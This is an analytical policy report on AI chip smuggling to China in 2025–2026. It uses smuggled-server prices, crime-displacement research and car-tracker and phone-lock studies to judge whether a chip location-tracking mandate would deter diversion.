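In late 2025, a smuggler who bought a server for $500,000 and sold it for $585,000 had $85,000 to cover expenses and risk. If handling and evasion cost $10,000 (an invented figure), $75,000 was left to compensate for the risk. The table shows the highest chance of seizure that different amounts left for risk would have covered, both for a smuggler facing the $5 million penalty used earlier and for a shell company that would lose only the server.

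| Assumption about late 2025 | Left for risk | Chance covered, $5 million penalty | Chance covered, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price $500,000 | $75,000 | 1.3% | 13% |
| Same, but the Chinese price included 13% tax | $8,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| US price $400,000, no tax | $175,000 | 3.1% | 30% |

The small premium therefore limits the loss that smugglers expected, but not their chance of being caught. Shell companies might have lost one server in eight and still kept smuggling at that price.

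The premium may also have been higher than 17%. Using the Financial Times' lower US price, it is 46%. The Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES reported a similar markup, 50%, on B200 servers in July 2025.

On any of these figures, though, people with a career or a fortune to lose were either staying out of the trade or expecting to be caught very rarely. Even the highest of the three sums would make up for a $5 million penalty only if the smuggler expected to incur it no more than about one time in 32. This is decent evidence that smugglers active in late 2025 did not feel very threatened.

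The price premium is poor evidence of how well deterrence works on potential smugglers who stay out of the market. The market price depends on what the last seller needed to meet demand will accept, so it doesn't show how much more the others would want. For example, 100 firms might be able to smuggle servers, but 90 of them might refuse to do it for less than $2 million a server. If the other ten can meet demand, the price stays near $585,000 and deterrence looks weak, even though it is keeping out 90% of the firms. If demand outgrows what those ten can supply, the price has to rise to at least $2 million before any other firm joins in. The 2026 price rise is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with several others.

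Buyers bear some of the risk too, and their losses don't appear in the quoted price. 财经杂志 reports that one company paid more than 8 million yuan for computer memory through a Hong Kong middleman, who emptied the account and left the territory. A buyer who fears this will pay less upfront, so the premium understates the real cost of getting the hardware.

### What pushed prices up in 2026

At least seven events or trends could have moved the price during the year. Some made it harder to supply smuggled servers, and others gave Chinese companies more reason to want them.

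| When in 2026 | What happened | Supply of smuggled servers | Demand for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| From January | Use of Chinese AI models soared | – | Up |
| March | US prosecutors indicted three men in the Super Micro case | Down | – |
| Spring | Approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China stalled | – | Up |
| 31 May | BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign units need licences for advanced chips | Possibly down | Up |
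| August | Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over server exports | Down | – |
| Early November | Reports emerged of Nvidia's limits on partners' Chinese business | Possibly down | Up |
| 16 November | BIS issued the remote-access rule | Down later, possibly up at first | Up |

Prices began to rise before the Super Micro arrests, so the arrests can't explain the start of the increase. Pan and colleagues reported that B300 prices had climbed since early in the year and then jumped when the grey market came under pressure. Demand was growing fast in the same months. Three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen, reported that use of their models in February and March was up to six or seven times the December level. Buyers also had fewer legal alternatives, because the H200 still hadn't reached China even though both governments had approved its export.

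The jump after the arrests is the best evidence for deterrence in the price record. All four of Reuters' sources linked the rise to pressure on the grey market. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) says the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder showed brokers and freight companies that the risk had risen, and that they diverted far less as a result, but it gives no figures for the volume.

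Even if the volume did fall, fear was only one possible reason. The arrests may also have cut off the accused men's own supply, or led honest manufacturers to screen customers more carefully, which would leave willing smugglers with nothing to sell. The lost supply probably didn't cause a price jump in spring, because BIS had put a hold on the main customer's shipments long before the indictment. Fear and better screening both remain plausible, and tracking could strengthen either.

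The prices of older chips help separate payment for smuggling risk from the effect of scarcity. By June, the price of A100 servers had risen even more steeply than that of B300 servers. Many A100s were already in China, so nobody had to be paid to smuggle them again. Their price rose because buyers couldn't get enough computing power of any kind. Deterrence could have caused some of that shortage if frightened smugglers were bringing in fewer new servers. But the extra money went to people who already owned old hardware as a result of the shortage, not as payment for risk.

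The timing of the price rise also suggests that the March arrests did not cause most of it. Between late 2025 and October 2026 the price of a B300 server rose by about $2.2 million, and more than three quarters of that rise came after June. In August smugglers were quoting delivery times of eight to twelve weeks. If delivery times were similar in spring, any smugglers scared off in late March would have left a gap in deliveries by June. Stocks in China may have delayed the effect on prices, and the August indictments in Taiwan may have scared off more smugglers. But the effect of a single shock in March should have faded, or at least levelled off, by the autumn.

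There was also a shortage outside China. The hourly rent for a B300 rose 70% in the year to the end of October, from $4.55 to $7.72, according to an index cited in The Next Web's *Asian data centres look to US buyers as US chip rules bite* (2026). Export enforcement in Southeast Asia can't account for much of that. If the price of Chinese servers had risen in line with those rents, it would have gone from $585,000 to about $990,000, which is close to the April price. Official US prices hardly moved, partly because buyers queued instead of outbidding one another. In November a new B300 order took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive.

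Nvidia's limits on its partners came to light too late to explain much of the price rise. Cloud providers abroad had been renting Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia told these providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Some customers who could no longer rent abroad would have looked for servers in China. But the limit became public in the same report as the $2.8 million October price. Unless partners had already been turning Chinese customers away for months, the limit could have caused only the last part of the rise, from $2.8 million to $3 million or more, which is no bigger than the difference between two traders' quotes.

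### The remote-access rule and the resale

The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the remote-access rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, or to transfer them within those countries, unless the recipient belongs to a qualifying US-headquartered company.

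In November rents rose in China and fell in the United States. A worldwide change in demand would have pushed both in the same direction. Chinese customers lost access to computing power abroad and competed for what was available at home. The foreign data centres that used to serve them had spare capacity. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, the startup that compiles the rental index, said providers across the region were trying to sell that capacity to American customers.

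Some owners tried to sell the chips themselves. Stan doesn't say exactly how many B300s were on offer, but 4,000 (an invented figure) would fill 500 servers, worth $275 million at the US price and $1.5 billion at the asking price in Shenzhen.

The rule could therefore increase smuggling for a while. It raised demand inside China and left owners in nearby countries with expensive chips they could no longer use as planned. If smugglers bought those chips, the added supply might lower the Chinese price without any improvement in deterrence. But the owners could also sell to legitimate buyers in the United States or Europe, who have good reason to pay close to full price for servers they can have immediately, since new orders take six months or more. Nvidia has also reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, which will reduce what smugglers can buy there later. Asking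 prices in Shenzhen were still around $3 million in early December, but that was only two weeks after the rule took effect, which is too soon to judge where the chips went.

### Price is not quantity

The United States wants fewer advanced chips in China, but a higher price for smuggled servers doesn't necessarily mean that fewer are arriving. Suppose 1,000 smuggled servers sell for $1 million each in one year, and the price rises to $2 million the next. A crackdown might have raised the price by cutting the number of servers to 700, but growing demand could also have raised it, and the higher price could then have drawn in enough smugglers to bring the number to 1,400.

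Even when enforcement is the only thing that has changed, the fall in purchases depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers react to price. For small changes, a price rise of x% cuts purchases by about e times x%. If buyers start with 100 servers at $1 million each and the price rises by 10%, the result is:

| Elasticity | Servers bought | Price | Smugglers' total revenue |
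|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | $1 million | $100 million |
| e = 0.3 | 97 | $1.1 million | $106.7 million |
| e = 1.5 | 85 | $1.1 million | $93.5 million |

When e is below 1, demand is inelastic, so enforcement raises smugglers' revenue. Becker and colleagues showed that smugglers then put more money and effort into the trade even as they deliver less. If sellers compete, most of the extra revenue goes to evasion, lost goods and penalties rather than profit. But smugglers who avoid being caught earn more, because the price has risen to cover punishments that only the others suffer.

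Enforcement still cuts the number of servers from 100 to 97. But that is a disappointing reduction, and the extra money can pay for better concealment.

Nobody has measured the price elasticity of demand for smuggled AI servers. For illegal drugs it is about 0.5, according to Becker and colleagues, but companies can switch to other hardware or rent computing power abroad more easily than an addict can switch drugs. The remote-access rule supports the aim of the controls by making it harder to rent abroad. But it probably also makes demand for smuggled servers less elastic, so that a given increase in smugglers' costs deters fewer purchases.

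The simple rule does not work for a price change as large as the one in 2026. With e = 0.3, it implies that a rise of more than 400% would cut purchases by more than 100%, which is impossible. If elasticity stays constant as the price rises, quantity is proportional to the price raised to the power −e. A rise from $585,000 to $3 million would then cut purchases by about 39% if e = 0.3 and by about 91% if e = 1.5, assuming that demand itself had not grown. Demand clearly did grow, so the number of smuggled servers could have fallen by half or risen during the year.

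### Two readings of a high premium

In spring 2026, commentators drew opposite conclusions from the same market. The news outlet Semafor took the April price as a sign that US restrictions were hurting China's technology industry. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, described a lucrative trade that appeared to be growing, with many people ready to break the rules for profit.

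Both can be right. A company that pays $3 million for a $550,000 server gets less than a fifth as many servers for its money, so the controls are hurting it. The seller may have made more than $2 million, which is a strong reason to smuggle another. A high premium shows that smugglers aren't bringing in enough servers to meet demand at anything near the US price, but not whether fear, lack of money or lack of stock is holding them back.

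Fear of enforcement alone probably doesn't explain the premium. If the whole November premium were compensation for risk, smugglers facing a $5 million penalty would have to expect to lose about three servers in ten, up from about one in 70 a year earlier. Nothing in the public record suggests that enforcement became twenty times more effective, and the enforcement agency's chip investigations had reportedly stalled. Smugglers could be overestimating the danger, but lack of money and stock are more obvious obstacles for newcomers. A source in the trade told 财经杂志 that suppliers with good access sold B300 servers only in batches of 128 or more. At US prices, a batch costs at least $70 million, which keeps out most newcomers whether or not they fear getting caught.

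Many people tried to join the trade. 财经杂志 describes former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners looking for B300s in Shenzhen, and 40 or 50 middlemen waiting outside a hotel where someone with servers was said to be staying. One of them spent two months in the city without completing a sale. The premium clearly attracted them, but they were looking for servers that were already in China or on the way, so their numbers don't show how many people were willing to take chips out of Malaysia or Taiwan. The people who held servers were more cautious and kept several middlemen between themselves and their buyers, partly because they feared being reported.

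Better data could settle much of this, especially the number of servers reaching China. Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025, and repeating them for 2026 would show whether smuggling shrank as the price rose. Seizure data would also help if the authorities published figures for AI servers alone and compared them with an estimate of total shipments, since more seizures may only mean more smuggling. Caulkins and Reuter similarly argue that if a drug market grows tenfold while enforcement grows only fivefold, each seller's risk falls by half.

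Delivery times need similar care, since both a crackdown and a rush of orders can lengthen them. The few available quotes suggest that a crackdown was not the cause of the higher price. In early August a trader offered delivery in eight to twelve weeks at $1.35 million, and a month later the contract at 10.3 million yuan (about $1.5 million) specified four to eight weeks. If smugglers were being frightened off, delivery should have become slower as the price rose. However, two quotes are far too few to establish a trend, and sellers' promises were unreliable. Records of why deliveries failed would be more informative, because they would show whether customs officers had seized a server, which is evidence of risk, or the seller had kept it for a richer buyer, which is evidence of scarcity.

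Traders' margins would show who collects the premium. If most of it goes to the people who move servers across borders, they are either charging for the risk they take or profiting from access that few others have. If it goes mainly to resellers in Shenzhen, who break no Chinese law by selling, little of it compensates anyone for the risk of getting caught, which tracking would increase.

If Congress passes a tracking mandate, the most useful comparison would be between chips it covers and similar chips it doesn't. Growing demand for computing power should raise the price of both. If covered chips became more expensive in China relative to the others, and fewer of them reached China, that would be much better evidence of deterrence than anything in the 2026 prices.

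## What happened when other valuable goods were tracked?

The best measurements of how tracking affects crime come from car theft. The LoJack car tracker cut theft sharply in American cities and in Mexico, and much of its benefit came from deterring thefts. Whether drivers without a tracker gained or lost depended on whether thieves could tell which cars had one.

### A tracker thieves could not see

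LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a pack of cards, hidden in one of many possible places inside a car. In the United States, the police switch it on remotely after the owner reports a theft, then follow the signal with specially equipped cars and helicopters. LoJack arrived in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 American markets by the end of 1994. Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has one.

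*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) used this gradual spread to measure deterrence. Thieves cannot avoid cars with LoJack, so the device doesn't make its own car less likely to be stolen than others. If it deters anyone, thefts of all cars should fall. According to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes on the study, the data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people between 1981 and 1994.

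Ayres and Levitt found a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller one in the rest of the state. Other crimes hardly changed, so there was no sign that car thieves had switched to burglary. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented about one theft a year, and that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after LoJack arrived. Those three city figures are less reliable, because crime was changing quickly in those years and some of the fall may have had other causes.

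These are large effects for a device that only about 2% of cars carried five years after it reached a city. The lecture notes explain how so few could matter. If 3% of cars have a LoJack, a thief who steals 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). A single LoJack can also lead the police to everything in a "chop shop", a workshop that strips stolen cars for parts. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 of them.

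Some of the fall in theft may be due to detection, because the arrest rate for stolen cars with LoJack was three times that for other stolen cars, and thieves in prison can't steal cars. The total number of thefts doesn't show how many thieves stopped out of fear and how many stopped because the police caught them.

Recovering stolen cars accounted for only a small part of LoJack's benefit. Owners got back 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars, and the average loss per theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. Yet owners and their insurers received less than 10% of the total benefit, and almost all the rest came from preventing thefts. A rough calculation gives a similar split. If thieves take 3% of cars a year (an assumed rate), each year a LoJack saves its owner or insurer about $90 and prevents a third of a theft, which is worth about $1,300, mostly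 to people who have never bought one.

### The same tracker, announced

In Mexico, Ford agreed to put LoJack in selected models at no extra charge, but only in certain states. The scheme began with the Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001 and expanded to three more states, including Mexico City, in 2002. The cars carried no stickers, but Ford's dealers advertised the scheme heavily, so anyone could learn which models had a tracker.

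Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004. The study compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for local trends. The usual method, comparing states with and without LoJack, would mislead if thieves had moved from the LoJack states to the others, because the others would then have had more thefts than they would have had without the scheme.

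Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, from about 247 a year to 128. A car that the police recovered still counted as a theft, so none of this fall comes from recoveries. But thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by 52%, or about 22 cars a year, which is 18% of the 119 thefts prevented. The increase was clearest in states within about 320 km, where the risk to these models more than doubled. The estimates for states farther away also showed increases, but they were too imprecise to rule out chance. Thieves seem to have wanted particular models, probably for their parts, and stolen them in nearby states instead.

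| | American cities | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Could thieves tell which cars had a tracker? | No | Yes, by model and state |
| Share of cars with one | About 2% of all cars after five years | All new cars of the chosen models |
| Measured effect | One theft prevented a year per three trackers | 48% fewer thefts of protected cars |
| Effect on places without trackers | Smaller fall in the rest of the state | 52% more thefts of the same models |

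Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models in the LoJack states, but the data could easily have missed one. Thieves were taking almost 3,900 of those other models a year. The scheme's estimated effect was 298 fewer thefts a year, with a margin of error from about 760 fewer to 165 more. An increase of 165 would have more than cancelled the 119 thefts the scheme prevented. The 18% is therefore good evidence of displacement to other states, but not a reliable total for all displacement.

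Recovery also mattered more in Mexico than in the United States. If the police recovered 95% of stolen LoJack cars and 48% of the others, as in Mexico generally, owners of the protected models would have lost about 128 cars a year for good before the scheme and about six afterwards. Roughly half of those 122 cars would have been saved because thieves never took them, and half because the police got them back. Deterrence accounts for most of the benefit in the American figures because it covered every car in the city, while only one car in 50 had a transmitter.

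Hidden trackers thus also protect goods that don't carry them, while announced trackers protect the goods that do and push some thieves towards the others. Both countries used the same device and thieves in both knew it existed, so the difference came from whether they knew which goods carried it.

A second result from Mexico suggests that tracking can deter thieves even when only some cars have it, if thieves can't tell which ones. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the recovery service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't tell who had paid. Theft was 51% lower in a car's first year and still 44% lower in its second. Some thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.

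A rule that covers named AI chip models would resemble the Mexican scheme, since smugglers could look up which chips report their location. Hidden trackers in shipments, or recalls of randomly chosen serial numbers, are closer to the American scheme. A government can combine the two approaches by requiring every covered chip to report its location and keeping secret which ones it will check in person.

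The car studies also give a reason not to rely on voluntary tracking. American owners bought too few LoJacks because most of the benefit went to other people. Ford hoped its scheme would sell more cars, but Gonzalez-Navarro found that the protected models did not gain market share. Ford ended the scheme in 2006 to cut costs. A data centre that volunteers to have its chips tracked would similarly be helping mostly others, unless it got something in return, such as faster approval of its next order.

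### Phones that stop working

A tracker shows where a stolen good is, whereas a lock makes it useless to whoever has it. Apple added such a lock, Activation Lock, to iPhones with iOS 7 in September 2013. A thief who wipes a locked phone cannot set it up again without the owner's password. iPhones could already report their location by then, but were still among the phones thieves in London targeted most.

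Ruda, Bradon and Halpern (2014), in *Stop Thief! How data can help prevent mobile phone theft*, used London police data to compare thefts of Apple and Samsung phones. In the 100 days after iOS 7 came out, thefts of Apple phones fell from about twice those of Samsung phones to about one and a half times. A reader who checked their chart objected that the ratio had instead fallen from about 4:1 to 3:1, with Samsung thefts roughly steady. Either way, thefts of Apple phones fell by about a quarter relative to Samsung. If the reader is right, thieves also didn't switch to Samsung phones in large numbers, at least not within three months.

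Figures from other cities also show declines, but they include no comparison phone. WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015) reports a 25% drop in iPhone snatching in New York after the lock arrived. In San Francisco the early drop was 38%, according to Business Insider's *This Feature May Be The Reason Why Fewer Smartphones Are Being Stolen*.

Thieves later found ways round the lock. Some used illicit software to reset iPhones, which sellers abroad could pass off as new, according to 9to5Mac. London had 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024. Apple blocked the software in 2026, after more than two years of police pressure. Sir Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police, said in June that thieves had not managed to reset "the vast majority" of phones stolen in recent weeks. Criminals are now starting to trick or threaten owners into giving up their passwords, according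 to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026).

It is too early to say how much the stronger lock reduced theft. Thefts in London had already fallen by 12% in 2025, before Apple's change. Sky News reported a 20.6% drop for January to May 2026, and police totals to the end of August imply a smaller drop of about 16% for June to August. TechRadar points out that the police had also started using e-bikes, drones and live facial recognition against phone thieves.

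In the smuggler's calculation set out earlier, a tracker raises the chance of being caught and a lock lowers the sale price. A lock works even in countries where the police take no interest, whereas a tracker is useful only if its signal gets out and someone acts on it. London's phone thieves often wrap stolen phones in foil to block the signal.

Still, one signal can expose a whole operation. In December 2024 the Metropolitan Police found about a thousand iPhones, almost all stolen, in a Hong Kong-bound box at a warehouse near Heathrow Airport. An owner had traced one of them there, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua, and the investigation that followed led to a suspected smuggling gang. A lock would have lowered the phones' value in Hong Kong without revealing where they were.

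### How often does crime move elsewhere?

The criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by making it harder, riskier or less rewarding. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the cases where someone looked for it. In 27% they found the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the people or places the project was meant to protect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises their results.

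| What offenders might change | Times examined | Displacement | Wider benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The overall figures look reassuring mostly because nearly half the examinations concerned changes of place, the only category in which wider benefits were more common than displacement. In the other four categories combined, displacement appeared in 28% of examinations and a wider benefit in 17%. Smugglers can avoid tracking by changing target, which means taking untracked chips, or by changing method, which means faking the signal. Changing country helps them less than it helped the Mexican thieves, because a chip required to report its location must still do so abroad.

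The percentages also measure how often displacement occurred, not how large it was. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction the project achieved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the original studies had weak designs, so the percentages are only a general guide. Researchers also tend to miss offenders who move to jurisdictions where they have no data, which is a serious gap for a cross-border trade.

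### How far does the comparison with AI chips hold?

A typical American car theft in the LoJack study cost the victim about $4,000, while sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million for a B300 server in November 2026. Smugglers can therefore justify far more effort to defeat a tracker than car thieves can. Tracking is also cheap relative to the price of a server, so a government could track every chip instead of one in 50. The smugglers' extra effort probably matters more than the wider coverage, because the car studies suggest that coverage beyond a few per cent adds little deterrence, while one good method of evasion could defeat many trackers at once.

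Chip smuggling also involves fewer and more professional offenders than car theft, which favours detection. Someone who ships servers by the hundred is exposed to hidden trackers in the same way as a busy chop shop, and closing one large network would matter far more than arresting one car thief. But the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely than casual offenders to look for new targets or learn new methods, so deterrence would probably be weaker than it was for cars, and displacement greater.

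LoJack relies on the owner to report the theft. The nominal owner of a diverted chip is often part of the scheme, so it will not report a theft and may keep the chip offline. This makes detection harder, because the authorities have to notice the loss themselves. Regular location checks can replace the owner's report, but they also produce false alarms. Export records name the company that received the chip, so detecting a diversion also identifies a suspect, whereas a car thief is usually a stranger. This should deter an established cloud provider more than LoJack deterred thieves, but it should deter a disposable shell company much less.

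A state-backed buyer would weaken deterrence further. A chop shop has to make a profit and fears a police raid, but a state-backed buyer could keep paying when the price rises, cover a smuggler's losses and supply the expertise to defeat a location check. How much this matters depends on how many buyers are state-backed.

The difference that counts most against chip tracking is weak enforcement at the destination. LoJack's makers say the police recover 90% of stolen cars fitted with it within 24 hours of the report, so a thief stood to lose the car as well as risk arrest. Even in Mexico, where the company ran the tracking itself because it did not fully trust the local police, only the police could take a car back. Once a chip has reached its buyer in China, nobody will take it back, even if a location check shows where it is, so smugglers have to fear only what might happen to them later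 or somewhere else.

The car results are a better guide to what tracking could do in Malaysia or Singapore, where the authorities can still seize a shipment. Once a shipment is beyond their reach, the phone lock is the closer model, since it works without help from the police. But software that could undo Apple's lock eventually appeared, and a Chinese AI company with many locked servers could assign far better engineers to the problem than London's phone thieves had.

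## Would smugglers switch to chips that are not tracked?

Some smugglers would switch. A mandate that covered only newly exported chips would at first miss millions already in data centres abroad, and smugglers could make up for all the smuggling it deterred by buying a few per cent of those. They would have far fewer untracked chips to buy if software updates made chips already in use report their location too.

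### What a mandate would leave out

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add a revised Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. It would require a security mechanism on advanced data centre chips when a company exports them, re-exports them or transfers them to a new user within a foreign country. A server running in Malaysia since 2025 would therefore need no mechanism while it stays with its owner. If the owner sold it to another Malaysian company, the requirement would apply, but a seller who is already breaking the law would ignore it.

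Chips inside the United States are exempt from tracking, however new they are, and smugglers already buy some there. A GamersNexus viewer met a smuggler who tested graphics chips in a Prius while driving around the western states. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes three American companies besides Super Micro, whose servers allegedly reached China through Southeast Asia. Those three companies account for only about 3,500 H100-equivalents, just over 1% of the total. Tracking chips abroad would make buying in the United States more attractive, but buying in bulk there would still be risky because American prosecutors can easily reach the buyers.

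Gaming cards are also exempt, because the text covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. Workstation cards are harder to classify. Nvidia sells its RTX 6000 Pro in desktop and server versions, and smugglers could switch to the desktop version if only the server version were tracked.

Chips too slow to need an export licence would also go untracked. But if a Chinese company bought those instead of smuggled B300s, the controls would be working as intended.

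### Which chips can a software update reach?

Chips sold before the mandate can still be tracked if they have the right security features, because location verification on those chips needs only new firmware.

| Chips | Computing per chip (H100 = 1) | Could an update make them prove their location? |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | About 2.5 | Yes |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 1 | Probably |
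| Ampere (A100) | About 0.3 | Uncertain |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | About 0.3 | Unlikely, and exempt anyway |

Nvidia's own software can cryptographically prove a chip's identity only on Blackwell and newer chips. Hopper's exclusion looks more like a product decision than a physical limit. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary but working prototype of location verification on the H100, a Hopper chip, and Intel (2026) supports remote identity checks on both the H100 and the B200.

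Software tracking is more doubtful for the A100 because its security features are weaker. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was examining options for both older generations. If software is not enough for the A100, only inspections or audits could cover it, because Huizenga's text does not let Commerce demand hardware changes.

An update also works only if the owner installs it, and an owner who plans to sell chips to China won't. Nvidia could discourage refusal by limiting technical support or new orders to owners who install the update. It has moved toward this by announcing that cloud companies outside the United States must use its monitoring software, but that requirement doesn't cover a reseller who keeps servers in a warehouse.

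### What buyers in China already settle for

Chinese institutions were buying older and weaker hardware before prices soared in 2026. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about 12 million yuan. One state institute bought four A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. It wanted them to control a container terminal remotely, which doesn't require the newest chips.

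These quantities are tiny, and prices give better evidence of how widely buyers were willing to substitute. James reports that between late 2025 and June 2026, the price of an A100 server rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in roughly the first half of 2026. Companies were also modifying gaming cards for inference (running finished AI models rather than training new ones).

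A gaming card's main weakness for this work is its memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, compared with 80 on an H100, and it lacks the fast links that let many data centre chips work as one. GamersNexus found repair shops in China that salvage processors from dead graphics cards and rebuild them with more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. The extra memory helps with inference, but the cards still lack the fast links, so they remain a poor substitute for data centre chips in large training runs.

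These increases came from scarcity and the rising cost of memory that James mentions, not from tracking. But they do show that buyers turn to old hardware when new chips are scarce, and buyers would probably do the same if tracking made new chips scarcer.

Switching to untracked chips weakens the export controls only if smugglers bring those chips into China. When one Chinese company buys A100s from another, China's total computing power stays the same. Because many A100s are already in the country, their price is weak evidence of how many more smugglers could bring in.

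The shortage could also ease for reasons unrelated to enforcement. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so that stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling through 2025. If Beijing let the chips in, A100 prices would probably fall regardless of smuggling.

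Second-hand prices outside China would be a better sign of displacement. A worldwide shortage should raise the price of a used H100 in both Malaysia and the United States. If the price rose more in Malaysia soon after a mandate began, smugglers might well be buying up untracked chips.

### Old chips per yuan and per watt

Even after A100 servers tripled in price, they cost less than B300 servers for the same raw computing. The table assumes eight chips per server and treats a B300 as equal to a B200, which is about 2.5 H100s by Epoch AI's figures. The power figures use Nvidia's ratings of 400 watts for an A100 and 1,000 watts for a B200.

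| | A100 server | B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 2.5 | 20 |
| Price per H100-equivalent, late 2025 | 80,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan |
| Price per H100-equivalent, June 2026 | 240,000 yuan | 400,000 yuan |
| Chip power per H100-equivalent | 1,250 watts | 400 watts |

The comparison depends on how many chips the traders' A100 servers held. If they held only four, the June price was 480,000 yuan per H100-equivalent, and the old hardware was the more expensive choice.

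Old chips need about three times as much electricity, but that hardly changes the cost. Drawing an extra 850 watts all year uses about 7,400 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 4,500 yuan at an assumed 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The buyer of an eight-chip A100 server saved 160,000 yuan per H100-equivalent in June. Even if cooling doubled that electricity cost, the saving would cover it for nearly 18 years.

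Size is a bigger problem. To match 1,000 B300s, a company would need about 7,800 A100s in nearly 1,000 servers, plus the buildings, cables and power supply to run them. Smuggling that many servers would also take more shipments, which would create more chances of seizure.

Comparing chips by raw computing power also overstates how useful old chips are. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents measure 8-bit operations per second, but not memory or the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that in one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. New chips have therefore improved much more for running agents than the operation count shows.

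### How long the old stock would matter

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If total capacity keeps growing at that rate, the chips in place when a mandate begins will make up 40% of capacity after one year (1 ÷ 2.5), 16% after two and 6% after three. If capacity for running AI agents keeps growing at last year's rate, those chips will make up 22% of it after one year and 5% after two.

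The old chips' share of the world's computing power falls because companies keep adding new ones. Judging by the low replacement rate at the US supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, most of the old chips keep working. Smugglers could therefore draw on them for years, even as their share became small.

That stock is many times larger than the number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of 22 million. Epoch AI's April correction implies about 20 million. If the stock grows 2.6 times a year, the larger total would reach about 57 million by the end of 2026.

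Delay would add to the supply of untracked chips. If Congress passed the Act this month and the requirement began a year later, about 85 million more H100-equivalents could enter service before it took effect, more than 100 times the estimated number smuggled through 2025. Some would go abroad with no reporting requirement.

Most of the stock is outside the places where smugglers usually buy. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10% in China. The remaining 18% comes to about 10 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers took 480,000 to China in 2025, so owners in the rest of the world could match that amount by selling less than 5% of what they have.

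### Would owners sell?

An owner who doesn't sell a chip can rent it out. In late November a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States. If an H100 rented for the same price per unit of computing, its owner would make at most about $25,000 a year. Sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million for a B300 server, or about $150,000 per H100-equivalent. If an old H100 sold for 60% of that, roughly the same discount as on A100s in June, its owner would get $90,000, or more than three years' rent.

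In late 2025 the same discount would have put the price at about $18,000, little more than a year's rental income at the time, so most owners would have done better to keep the chip. High prices in China therefore encourage owners to sell untracked chips and also attract new smugglers. Smugglers would switch to untracked chips most when scarcity had already weakened deterrence.

Smugglers and brokers would take part of the $90,000, and the owner would risk losing access to new chips. Legitimate demand is also strong, and replacements take months to arrive. CNAS (2026) describes a shortage so serious that every chip sent to China is one fewer for American companies and allies.

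Servers are more likely to be smuggled once a data centre no longer wants them. When a company replaces its H100s, a reseller may buy the old ones and ask few questions about the next customer. The largest supply of untracked chips could therefore reach the second-hand market several years after a mandate begins, when those chips are less useful but cheap.

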